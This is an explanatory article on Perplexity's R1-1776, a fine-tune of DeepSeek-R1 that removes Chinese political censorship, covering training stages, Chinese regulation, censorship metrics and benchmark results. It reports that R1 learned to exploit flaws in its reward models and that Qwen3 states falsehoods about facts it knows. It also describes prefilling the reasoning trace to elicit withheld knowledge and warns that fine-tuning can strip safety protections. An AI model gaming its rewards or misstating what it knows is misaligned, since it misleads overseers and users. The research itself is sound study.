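# Removing Political Censorship from Chinese Language Models by Retraining: R1-1776 and Similar Models

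## DeepSeek-R1, open weights and the places where censorship can enter

R1-1776 is a large language model that the American search company Perplexity released in February 2025. It is a retrained version of DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a month earlier. Perplexity retrained the model to answer political questions that the original either refuses or answers with the Chinese government's account. Companies and hobbyists have altered other Chinese models for the same purpose, a practice called decensoring. The results are evidence about how firmly the developers built political controls into the original models.

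Perplexity's retrained model, R1-1776, is supposed to give factual answers to questions that DeepSeek's chatbot avoids, such as what happened at Tiananmen Square. On June 4, 1989, Chinese troops and tanks crushed weeks of peaceful protest in Beijing and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. When the German broadcaster DW asked DeepSeek's chatbot about it in Chinese and in English, the chatbot began a reply each time, then replaced it with "Let's talk about something else". Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the download, describes the retraining as a way to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship and reports a test on more than 1,000 sensitive examples in several languages.

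The comparison is imperfect because the model is only one part of a chatbot, and DW's test alone doesn't show which part withdrew the answer. Perplexity could change only the model, the part DeepSeek had released.

### What DeepSeek released

A language model consists mainly of a large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how likely each possible next piece of text is, given the text so far. Pretraining sets the weights by having the model predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue text but does not yet behave like an assistant. All training after this stage is called post-training. It includes fine-tuning, which trains the model on chosen examples of prompts and good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes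 answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out a reasoning trace that works through the question before it answers. DeepSeek's service shows this trace to users, and the political control is sometimes visible in it. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) describes a conversation about the 2008 Wenchuan earthquake in which the trace included reasoning about how to avoid prompting "negative comments" about the government. The answer gave no figures, only an assurance that the official statistics were scientifically rigorous.

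The full model has 671 billion weights, of which about 37 billion are active for each token. Few people own hardware that can run it, so DeepSeek also released six smaller, distilled models with between 1.5 and 70 billion weights, which it trained on R1's training examples. Quantization also saves memory, by storing each weight at lower precision. It shrinks a model of R1's size from about 1,340 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight to about 340 gigabytes at 4 bits.

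Anyone who has the weights can run the model without DeepSeek's app, study its internal workings, write the opening words of its reasoning trace, or train it further and publish the result. Perplexity took the last option, fine-tuning R1 on curated question-and-answer pairs, as *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports. Others have since built on R1-1776, whose download page lists 11 further fine-tuned versions and 12 quantized ones. DeepSeek's own researchers, Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), warn in *DeepSeek-R1* that further fine-tuning of a public model could compromise its built-in safety protections.

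### How DeepSeek trained R1

R1 began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. DeepSeek then post-trained it in four stages.

| Stage | Training material | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | Worked solutions in a readable, conversational style | "Thousands" of examples |
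| 2. Reasoning reinforcement learning | Problems with checkable answers | 26,000 in mathematics, 25,000 in programming, 22,000 in science, 15,000 in logic |
| 3. Fine-tuning on selected outputs | Correct outputs of the stage 2 model, plus general examples | 804,745 samples |
| 4. General reinforcement learning | Reasoning problems, plus prompts that test helpfulness and harmlessness | 66,000 helpfulness prompts and 12,000 harmlessness prompts, besides the reasoning problems |

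The traces for the first stage came from R1-Zero, an experimental model DeepSeek had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning alone. R1-Zero solved problems well but wrote badly, mixing Chinese and English within a single trace. DeepSeek kept the traces that reached correct answers, had its assistant model DeepSeek-V3 tidy them, and used human annotators to check the style.

In the second stage, most of the score came from fixed rules. Mathematical answers were scored on whether they matched a reference and programs on whether they passed their tests, and none of these problems involved Chinese politics. A further reward favored reasoning traces that stayed in one language.

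The third stage introduces general conversation in bulk. About 600,000 of its samples are reasoning outputs, for which DeepSeek had the stage 2 model answer each prompt several times and kept only correct responses. The other 200,000 or so cover writing, factual questions, translation, the model's descriptions of itself and some software engineering, and for these DeepSeek reused parts of DeepSeek-V3's fine-tuning data. DeepSeek used the combined samples to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3-Base rather than the stage 2 model, so the first two stages shaped the final R1 only through the samples they had helped to produce. The six distilled models were trained on the same 800,000 or so samples, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

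For the fourth stage, DeepSeek trained two further models to score answers that no rule can check. One rates helpfulness and was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. The other rates safety and was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" under guidelines that Guo and colleagues describe only as predefined. The helpfulness score is based on the final answer alone, while the safety score also covers the reasoning trace. Only the last 400 of the 1,700 training steps used general prompts and these two models' scores, because longer training with them taught R1 to exploit flaws in the scoring.

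The arithmetic of this stage shows how a score can turn into a habit. For each prompt the model writes a group of *G* answers with scores *r*₁ to *r*_G, and the training procedure computes an advantage for each one:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose that 4 of 16 answers decline a sensitive question, and that the safety model scores those 4 as 1 and the other 12 as 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each refusal gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each real answer about −0.6. This can happen without an explicit rule about Tiananmen, as long as the safety model was trained on labels that rank real answers to such questions as unsafe. Whether DeepSeek's labels did so is a separate question, tied to which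 stage installed the controls.

### Three places where control can enter

Censorship can first enter through the pretraining text. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, use the term "censorship bias" for the effect of training a model on text already shaped by state censorship, including self-censorship by writers. Views that censors routinely remove become less likely in the model's output, even if its developer does not intend this. R1 evidently learned the facts about 1989 anyway. The Bau Lab's *Auditing AI Bias* describes an experiment in which researchers made R1's reasoning trace begin with the words "I know this", and the model went on to recount the events at Tiananmen Square in detail that it does not normally give. Retraining therefore did not have to teach R1 this history from scratch, though the result for one famous event is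 weak evidence about obscure ones.

The second place censorship can enter is post-training, where a developer can reward refusals directly or supply example answers that repeat the official position. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so the censorship is not a separate component that can be removed. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists the idea of a screen in front of an otherwise neutral model among common errors. Because the censorship is in the weights, an outsider can in principle overwrite it with further training, but only tests on retrained models can show how much of it is overwritten.

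Guo and colleagues describe the filter that DeepSeek runs around its official app. After each exchange, the system compares the user's query with a list of keywords. If one matches, it sends the conversation to DeepSeek-V3 with eleven safety standards, and it withdraws the answer if DeepSeek-V3 finds a violation. The second standard requires compliance with local policies, laws and regulations. This procedure is consistent with what users saw. In PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025), the app correctly names the photograph of a man in front of a column of tanks, gets as far as the date and the place, and then replaces the text with an apology. A model that had learned to refuse would be unlikely to start answering first.

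The filter causes many of the app's refusals. DeepSeek tested R1 with and without it on 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harmful behavior and ethics. Adding the filter raised the share of questions R1 refused from 5.6 to 27.3 percent and lowered the share of unsafe responses from 25.2 to 8.5 percent. These figures can't be applied to questions about Tiananmen or Taiwan, because none of the four categories is political, but they show that judging the weights by the app is misleading.

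A downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1 contains only what pretraining and post-training put into the weights, while the filter stays on DeepSeek's servers. Plenty of censorship still seems to remain in the model. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* reports one user's finding that a locally run copy changed the subject and also repeated official propaganda. This is a single anecdote, and the copy may well have been one of the distilled models.

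An older comparison supports the same conclusion. In 2024, Yu, in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, tested Chinese models with seven political statements and a handful of open questions, both on the international platform Hugging Face and on the developers' own Chinese sites. Alibaba's Qianwen and the model Baichuan gave more liberal answers on Hugging Face, while DeepSeek's model at the time took the government's side on both. The test was small, and Qianwen and Baichuan sometimes reversed their answers when Yu repeated a question, but DeepSeek's consistency is what one would expect if the censorship were in the weights.

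### What Chinese rules require

The legal basis is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since August 15, 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans, among other things, content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Article 14 requires providers that discover illegal content to stop or remove the output and to correct the model, for instance by further training. An April 2023 draft would have required every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering a service to the public. According to the Library of Congress (2023), the final text limits this requirement to services that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, which must also file their algorithms with the authorities. By November 2025, 611 services and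 306 apps had completed the registration, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

The Measures govern services offered to the public in mainland China. They exempt organizations that develop a model without offering it to that public, and they do not mention weights that a developer posts for download. The Measures alone therefore seem to have allowed DeepSeek to keep all its political controls in the app and release a model without them, but the technical standards make that harder.

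The standard that applied when DeepSeek built R1 was TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. It reaches all three places:

- **Training text.** A developer must sample each source before and after collecting from it, and may not use the source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". From the sources that pass, it must still filter such material out.
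- **The model's answers.** The developer must compile at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should not. On random draws of 300 or more from each set, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first kind and at most 5 percent of the second.
- **Filters.** The service must check what users type. The developer also keeps a library that should contain at least 10,000 keywords and receive weekly updates.

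The second set of questions has to cover China's political system, its image, its history and its "heroic martyrs", so a model that refused every question about China would fail. A separate test requires at least 90 percent of sampled outputs to be free of the 31 listed risks, which include harming the image of the state. Together the two tests favor answers in line with the official account over blanket refusal. They are not especially strict, however. Developers write their own question sets, and CEIAS points out that a model can stay under the 5 percent ceiling and still refuse many harmless questions that are close to a forbidden topic.

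That 90 percent test is also why an app filter would not have been enough. TC260 defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a developer has to achieve most of the required compliance through the weights alone.

A national standard based on the 2024 document took effect on November 1, 2025, too late to have shaped either R1 or R1-1776. The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which lists DeepSeek among the drafting organizations, keeps the 5 percent limit on sources and the 90 percent test of raw output but moves the two refusal rates into an appendix of reference methods. The duty to refuse extreme questions stays in the main text but moves from the measures for running a service to those for the safety of the model's output. Chinese developers have continued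 to release weights with the controls built in. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports strong censorship in DeepSeek-R1-0528, Qwen3.5-397B and MiniMax-M2.5, three later open-weight models from different companies.

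## What counts as political censorship in a model

Political censorship in a model is any trained behavior that keeps it from giving a plain factual answer on a topic sensitive to the Chinese government. China's technical standard requires a model to refuse some political questions and to give acceptable answers to others, so a compliant model can withhold a fact without refusing to answer. Censorship takes four forms, and a test that counts only refusals misses three of them.

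### Four behaviors

A refusal is a response that declines to answer or changes the subject. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) records an example from an earlier DeepSeek model. When asked for information about Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, the model replied that it could not answer and that it was an assistant meant to be "helpful and harmless".

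A state-aligned answer replaces the documented facts with the Chinese government's account. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked R1 for the historical background to Taiwan's independence movement. Its answer described Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China's sacred territory", presented future reunification under the Communist Party as desirable, and left out the movement's history.

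An omission is an answer that leaves out a fact central to the question, though everything it does state may be true. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked about the government's internet censorship. One Chinese model replied that the state manages the internet in accordance with the law, and never mentioned the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites.

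An invention is a false claim that is not part of the government's account. For example, Pan and Xu received a response from a Chinese model that identified Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

A single response can combine several of these. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, collected 21,708 responses from nine models that read images as well as text. Among the responses that advanced the official account, 75 percent replaced a sensitive subject with a harmless one and 52 percent openly endorsed the official position. One model called a detention facility a vocational training center, which is state-aligned because the government uses that label. Another response described a column of tanks in Beijing as a military parade, which is closer to invention.

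Refusals are by far the easiest of the four to detect. A search for typical refusal phrases caught 73 percent of the explicit refusals in Yang and colleagues' data but only 4.6 percent of the slanted answers. This difference increasingly matters because newer models in Alibaba's Qwen family refuse less and slant their answers more.

### Ignorance and ordinary caution

A wrong or incomplete answer may only mean that the model lacks the relevant information. Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics and counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it conveyed none of the key points. In Chinese, DeepSeek's rate of completely inaccurate answers was about 22 percent, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the models from outside China. The lower range gives a rough idea of how many errors to expect from missing information alone, but it doesn't identify which of DeepSeek's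 errors had that cause.

A model's behavior across repeated attempts is better evidence of whether it knows the facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* reports that Alibaba's Qwen3 models usually state falsehoods about subjects such as the Falun Gong religious movement, but occasionally answer correctly. When shown its own answers as another system's work, Qwen3 could also identify the false ones almost as well as an uncensored model. Neither result would be likely if the model lacked the facts.

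Refusals can also have an innocent explanation, because nearly every developer trains its models to decline requests for help with weapons or attacks. Naseh and colleagues separate the two cases by comparing R1 with a set of reference models. They call it global censorship when all the models decline a request, and local censorship when R1 restricts its answer and the reference models do not. An existing public collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics was a poor test of local censorship, because OpenAI's o3-mini-high declined about 83 percent of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful and merely had a Chinese setting.

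Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, compared requests that differed only in the country named. Chinese models refused more often when the activity took place in China than in a foreign or fictional setting, which general caution can't easily explain. Political control also covers more than criticism of the state. The same models were more likely to refuse help with organizing people than with expressing an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

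The distinction between local and global censorship relies on American models as the baseline, a weakness that Liu and colleagues' method avoids. According to Fortune (2026), the Oversight Board tested ten commercial models and found that American ones sometimes behaved as though authoritarian countries' speech limits applied to users elsewhere. If R1 and an American model both decline a question for that reason, the comparison will classify a political refusal as global censorship.

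### Questions that R1 censors and other models answer

To find cases of local censorship, Naseh and colleagues collected 1,965 articles that Chinese censors had deleted. The articles came from an archive kept by China Digital Times, an independent outlet that monitors the Chinese internet. The researchers extracted sensitive keywords from them and used ChatGPT to reduce the keywords to 96 categories of people, events and themes.

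They then gathered questions on these topics. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 1,164 of them, some from fixed templates and some specific to a person or event. They took the rest from two collections of about 85 million posts each, one from Twitter and one from Reddit, keeping only clear English questions about China.

Three American models screened the resulting questions, and the researchers dropped any that at least one model flagged as unsafe or harmful. They then asked R1 the remaining questions and kept the roughly 10,030 that it censored. GPT-4o had generated about 1,030 of these, so nearly nine in ten of the generated questions remained after both steps. International affairs involving China were the most common subject, and Taiwan and the Communist Party also came up often. The Tiananmen protests were the most frequent event and Xi Jinping the most frequent person.

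R1 refused outright in only 2.7 percent of these cases. In the other 97.3 percent, it gave a template-like answer that was positive about China. The reasoning trace was empty in every case. Counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of the censorship in this set.

The researchers chose the questions because R1 censored them, so the totals don't show how R1 treats a typical question on a sensitive topic. A second test, which comes closer to showing this, used 30 new questions that GPT-4.1 wrote for each of the 96 categories. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90 percent of the questions in 86. The lowest rate was 67 percent, for the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's industrial campaign that ended in mass famine.

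Naseh and colleagues also translated the 10,030 questions into three languages, and put the English versions to other DeepSeek models.

| Model | Language | Questions that drew a template answer or refusal |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | English | 100% (by selection) |
| R1 | Chinese | 99.57% |
| R1 | Korean | 81.34% |
| R1 | Farsi | 61.16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | English | 13.40% |
| Six distilled R1 models | English | 0.15% to 0.30% |

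English scores 100 percent by construction, so only the comparison among the other three languages is informative. Naseh and colleagues suggest that the order may reflect how much weight each language had in the censorship training.

The low figures in the table should be read with caution because, for the translated questions, GPT-4.1 was instructed to count partial answers and factual errors as uncensored when it sorted the responses. The measure therefore doesn't capture omissions or inventions, and a distilled model with a score near zero could still leave out a great deal. However, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed* gives the result some independent support. It found that the largest distilled model states falsehoods at a significantly lower rate than R1.

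Distillation can pass on censorship when the training examples contain it. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus 30 censored answers about Taiwan. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 further questions about Taiwan, and to some on other Chinese topics. DeepSeek's distilled models probably avoided this because their training samples included few censored answers.

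R1 showed no censorship when asked to summarize or translate the deleted articles and a set of Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, which suggests that direct questions trigger it. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when the researchers ran it locally, although the version on Alibaba's website was much stricter.

### Omissions about political figures

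Omission is harder to measure because someone has to decide what an answer should have contained. Noels and colleagues call refusals "hard censorship" and answers that leave out or play down key facts "soft censorship". They gave 14 models from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the name of each of 2,371 political figures. They prompted each model in whichever of the six official United Nations languages (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish) it supported.

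Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3 percent were refusals. Another 8.8 percent did not match the person's Wikipedia page, and the researchers set these aside as hallucinations, reasoning that a developer is unlikely to steer a model toward making things up. Under this rule, the answer that called Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist would have been left out of the count as an ordinary error.

Refusals tended to concern the politics of the developer's own country. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, and two Russian models refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. Google's Gemini showed a similar pattern when its default safety filters were on. Most of its refusals were about figures from the United States and other developed countries.

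The form of a refusal also hints at its source. Noels and colleagues treat error messages and identical stock replies as signs of a filter around the model, and refusals with varied wording as a product of the model's own training. DeepSeek's service produced some of the error messages, and retraining the model could not have changed those.

To detect omissions, a separate model read each description and noted whether it credited the person with advancing certain norms or accused them of violating them. The norms came from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and a list of international crimes. When at least 80 percent of the models mentioned a point, the researchers counted its absence from another model's answer as soft censorship. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan had a low refusal rate for Chinese figures but a high omission rate, so a test of refusals alone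 would make it look fairly open. But its answers were also little more than a third as long as DeepSeek's, and short answers leave things out for harmless reasons.

The evidence on China is limited. In English, the models' responses agreed on at least one accusation or credit related to crimes for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so each additional figure with an omission raises a model's omission rate by 11 percentage points. Most of the models are Western, and Noels and colleagues warn that the consensus may therefore overstate omissions by non-Western models.

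### Hard cases and standards of neutrality

Suppose a user asks about the Chinese government's record in Tibet, and the model replies only with accurate statements about new railways and rising incomes. Yang and colleagues do not penalize an answer for agreeing with an official position if it conveys the expected facts and adds no slant. The Tibet answer fails that condition because it omits expected facts, though the same words would be a complete answer to a question about railways.

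This judgement assumes that neutrality means completeness, measured against a list of facts drawn up in advance, so it depends heavily on which facts are listed. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed* took its list of about 1,500 facts from answers by OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, had a second model verify them, and kept only those that appeared in at least 3 of 20 answers to a question. A true fact that GPT-4.1-mini rarely mentions can't count as missing under this method.

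Even when people agree on the facts, whether a response is slanted is partly a matter of opinion. Yang and colleagues had three human experts label the same 200 responses. The experts' agreement was 0.97 on whether a response was a refusal and 0.39 on whether it was state-aligned, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A difference of a few points in the rate of state-aligned answers is therefore less reliable than the same difference in the refusal rate.

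A loaded question raises another problem, because a model may object to the wording and not the topic. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, had GPT-4o reduce provocative prompts to their bare topics and then asked models whether they could answer questions about these. They treat a refusal of the bare topic as censorship. If *R*ᵣ is the refusal rate for the original prompts and *R*_c the rate for the bare topics, the share of refusals that disappears is

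$$S = 1 - \frac{R_c}{R_r}$$

A model that refuses 40 percent of the original prompts and 10 percent of the bare topics has an *S* of 0.75, so three quarters of its refusals depended on the wording. The test is lenient because answering a question about Tiananmen with the official account does not count as a refusal. Yadav and colleagues deliberately leave such answers out of their study.

If a model refuses a provocatively worded prompt but gives a full account when asked neutrally, it has not withheld any facts. The refusal is still political control if the model accepts equally provocative prompts about other countries. Yadav and colleagues show that Qwen 2.5 does this, refusing a prompt with a Chinese setting but answering one with a French setting. The standard here is equal treatment of countries, so applying it doesn't require deciding how much provocation a model should tolerate.

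Contested sovereignty is the hardest case because the test itself can favor one side. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and English. An answer passed only if it wasn't evasive, used none of a list of Beijing's phrases, and acknowledged the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China, Taiwan's official name. R1 failed all ten questions in both languages.

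Some of Ko's questions have plain factual answers, such as who governs Taiwan and who its president is. Hiding these facts is political control by any reasonable standard. Governments disagree, however, about whether Taiwan is a country. Several American models scored lower in Chinese than in English, and their failed Chinese answers more often cited Beijing's perspective. A response that reports both positions and states who governs the island is not state-aligned, because it presents the Chinese government's account alongside the facts instead of replacing the facts with it.

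Ko tests whether a model recognizes Taiwan's sovereignty. The alternative is to test whether it reports the dispute fairly. A model retrained to repeat Taipei's position instead of Beijing's could pass Ko's test but fail the other, because it would still give users a one-sided account.

### Different results for different behaviors

Naseh and colleagues' test of R1-1776 produced very different results for refusals and accuracy. The retrained model gave no template answers or refusals to any of the 10,030 questions. The researchers then compared its answers to 600 of the questions with those of the original R1, which they had induced to reason before it replied. GPT-4.1 judged the original more accurate in 58 percent of cases, and o3 in 62.5 percent.

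In one of these answers, R1-1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 classified both claims as false. These claims do not serve the Chinese government, so they are errors rather than political control, but the user still does not get the facts.

Retraining can remove a model's refusals but leave its state-aligned answers, or remove both while the model still omits the most important information. Showing that a model is free of censorship therefore requires separate evidence on refusals, state-aligned answers and omissions, since a refusal rate of zero only covers the first.

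## How Perplexity built R1-1776

Perplexity released R1-1776 on February 18, 2025. The company wanted to use R1 in its own products. eWeek quotes Perplexity's AI team as saying that it could not use R1's reasoning "without first mitigating its bias and censorship". The number in the name is the year of the American Declaration of Independence.

One of the team's examples was a question about how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. R1 restated China's claim to the island and made no forecast. The retrained model analyzed the risks, including Chinese export bans, tariffs and cyberattacks against American firms. The problem therefore extended beyond a few famous events to ordinary business questions with a political premise.

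### From 300 topics to 40,000 prompts

Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* reproduces Perplexity's account of how it collected its training questions. Human experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party is known to censor. Perplexity used these topics to develop a multilingual classifier, which estimates how likely a text is to concern a censored topic. It ran the classifier on user prompts and kept those flagged with high confidence. It used only prompts that users had explicitly agreed to let it train on, and it removed any that contained personal data. This left 40,000 prompts in several languages.

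In an invented example, a user asks in Spanish why the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily closed in 2021. Press freedom in Hong Kong is on the experts' list, and the classifier gives the prompt a score of 0.97, above a cutoff of 0.95. The user has agreed to training and the prompt names no private person, so it stays in the dataset. If the user had added that a named former colleague was now hiding in Taipei, the personal-data filter should have removed the prompt. The filter probably removes some of the most specific questions, because people with a personal connection to an event tend to mention names.

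The high cutoff matters because sensitive prompts are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of every million user prompts concern a censored topic. A loose cutoff that catches 990 of them but also flags 1 percent of other prompts produces about 9,990 false alarms, so only 9 percent of the flagged prompts belong in the dataset. A strict cutoff might catch only 600 but flag 1 in 10,000 of the others, which is about 100 false alarms, so 86 percent of the flagged prompts belong. The 400 it misses are likely to be indirect, such as a question about "May 35th", a phrase Chinese internet users adopted for June 4 to get past censors.

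Perplexity selected prompts by topic and does not mention checking how R1 answered each one. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* says the 40,000 prompts had previously triggered censored responses, but Perplexity says they triggered the classifier. R1 may therefore have already answered some of them well. The dataset averages about 133 prompts per topic, but obscure topics probably have many fewer, since people ask about Taiwan far more often than about a minor dissident.

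### Why the answers needed reasoning traces

Perplexity then needed an accurate, well-reasoned response to each prompt, which the company called one of its biggest challenges, according to The Decoder. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that each response also had to contain a reasoning trace similar to the ones R1 normally writes.

For the Apple Daily prompt, the trace might start with the user's question about why the newspaper closed. It would then cover the events of June 2021, when police arrested senior editors and executives under Hong Kong's national security law and the authorities froze company assets. It might add that the government called this a security matter unrelated to journalism. The answer would then explain in Spanish that the newspaper could no longer operate and printed its last edition on June 24, and it would present the government's view as the government's own.

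The trace is necessary because, as Naseh and colleagues found, R1 skips its reasoning when it censors. Examples with an answer and no trace would have trained the model to go on skipping it. The standard formula for fine-tuning makes this clear, though Perplexity has not published the one it used. For a prompt *x*, a trace *z* and an answer *a*, training raises

$$\log p(z, a \mid x) = \log p(z \mid x) + \log p(a \mid x, z)$$

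The first term on the right measures how likely the model is to write this trace for this prompt, and the second measures how likely it is to give this answer after the trace. Suppose R1 ends its trace immediately on 95 percent of attempts at the Apple Daily question and begins the example's trace on the other 5 percent. The penalty for the opening word is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, which pushes the weights strongly toward reasoning. Once the model begins that way 90 percent of the time, the penalty is only about 0.1. An example with an empty trace would have the opposite effect, because it rewards the model for ending its trace immediately.

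However, making the model reason would not have been enough. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) examined 300 responses from the 70-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Nearly all the refusals (96 percent) had an empty trace, but only 60 percent of the responses with an empty trace were refusals. The others included brief harmless answers and longer ones that followed official Chinese positions. When the researchers forced an empty trace on 100 harmless questions, the model refused only 3, so although an empty trace is a good sign of a refusal, it does little to cause one.

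A model can also reason at length and still refuse to answer. Naseh and colleagues show a response from Alibaba's QwQ-32B to a request to summarize what happened in Tiananmen Square. Its reasoning trace recounts the students' demands, martial law and the killings, then concludes that the model can't discuss politically sensitive subjects, and the final answer gives no summary. Perplexity's examples had to train both the reasoning and the final answer, so that the model would reason about the question and then report its conclusions.

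The reasoning traces probably also protected R1's general ability. Perplexity wanted the model for its reasoning, and training it on 40,000 answers without reasoning could have made it reason less in mathematics or programming too. Perplexity has not released a version trained without the traces, so nobody outside the company can measure how much difference they made.

Perplexity trained the model with NeMo 2.0, Nvidia's software for training large models, eWeek reports. Training on the Apple Daily example slightly changes weights that the model also uses to answer other questions. Perplexity needed this overlap because 40,000 examples can't cover everything a user might ask. If the training generalizes, the model should also explain why Stand News, another Hong Kong outlet, closed later that year, even if no example mentions it.

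### Perplexity's own tests

Perplexity tested the models on more than 1,000 multilingual examples. Human annotators and language-model judges assessed how likely each model was to evade a question or give an "overly sanitized" response. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that R1 censored about 85 percent of the sensitive questions and DeepSeek-V3 about 73 percent. Among the American models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet censored around 5 percent, OpenAI's o3-mini about 1 percent and GPT-4o none. R1-1776 also censored none.

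A count of zero does not rule out a small failure rate. If a model censors a share *p* of questions, the chance of seeing no case in 1,000 independent questions is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which drops below 5 percent once *p* exceeds 0.3 percent. The true rate for questions like those in the test is therefore probably below 0.3 percent, if the judges caught every case. The calculation does not apply to other kinds of questions. Perplexity chose both the training topics and the test questions, and it has not reported whether the test included sensitive topics absent from the training data.

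The test covers more than refusals, since an answer that repeats the official account should count as sanitized, but it does not measure accuracy. R1-1776 wrongly called Qin Yongmin a student leader of the 1989 protests, and that answer would pass because it is neither evasive nor sanitized.

Perplexity also checked whether the retraining had damaged R1's reasoning, and it describes R1 and R1-1776 as "on par". Their scores differed by a few tenths of a percentage point on three of the four public benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects), DROP (reading comprehension that often requires arithmetic) and MATH-500 (500 competition problems). On the fourth, AIME 2024, which has 30 difficult high-school competition problems, one model scored 79.8 percent and the other 80.96. That gap of about 1.2 points is too small to show a loss or a gain, because a single AIME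 problem counts for 3.3 points.

The benchmarks support Perplexity's conclusion about mathematics and general knowledge. But they contain little or nothing about Chinese politics, the subject Perplexity retrained the model on and the one where new errors would be most likely.

### The smaller Llama-based version

Perplexity released a second, smaller R1-1776 model a few days after the first. Featherless' *r1-1776-distill-llama-70b* (2025), a page from a model-hosting company, dates the release to February 21. The full R1-1776 has 671 billion weights and comes directly from DeepSeek-R1. The smaller model has about 70 billion and began as Llama, which the American company Meta pretrained. DeepSeek fine-tuned Llama on R1's training examples, and Perplexity then retrained the result.

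It isn't clear what Perplexity used for this last step. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* describes the model as a distilled version of R1-1776, which suggests it learned from the larger model's outputs. The file information lists DeepSeek's distilled Llama as the starting point, but that would also be true if Perplexity had instead trained it on the original 40,000 examples. The page gives exact scores, while the larger model's page shows scores only in charts.

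| Test | DeepSeek's distilled Llama | Perplexity's retrained version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Censorship (lower is better) | 80.53 | 0.2 | −80.33 |
| MMLU | 88.52 | 88.40 | −0.12 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 65.2 | 65.05 | −0.15 |
| DROP | 84.55 | 84.83 | +0.28 |
| MATH-500 | 94.5 | 94.8 | +0.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 70 | 70 | none |
| Perplexity's internal benchmarks (average) | 47.64 | 48.4 | +0.76 |

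If the first row is a percentage of about 1,000 responses, the retrained version censored about two of them. The 80.53 figure is more surprising, because Naseh and colleagues tested DeepSeek's distilled models and found template answers or refusals on at most 0.30 percent of their English questions. For DeepSeek-V3 they found 13.4 percent, which is also far below Perplexity's 73.

Differences in method could account for much of this. Perplexity's judges also counted evasive or sanitized answers, and the questions were in several languages. The low figure for the distilled Llama is hard to accept as a general rate, since *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* found that the same model refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, protests and several other political subjects. If Perplexity's broader definition explains the gap, the fall from 80.53 to 0.2 is stronger evidence than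 a fall in refusals alone, because many slanted answers disappeared as well. Checking this would require the test questions and the judges' instructions, neither of which Perplexity has released.

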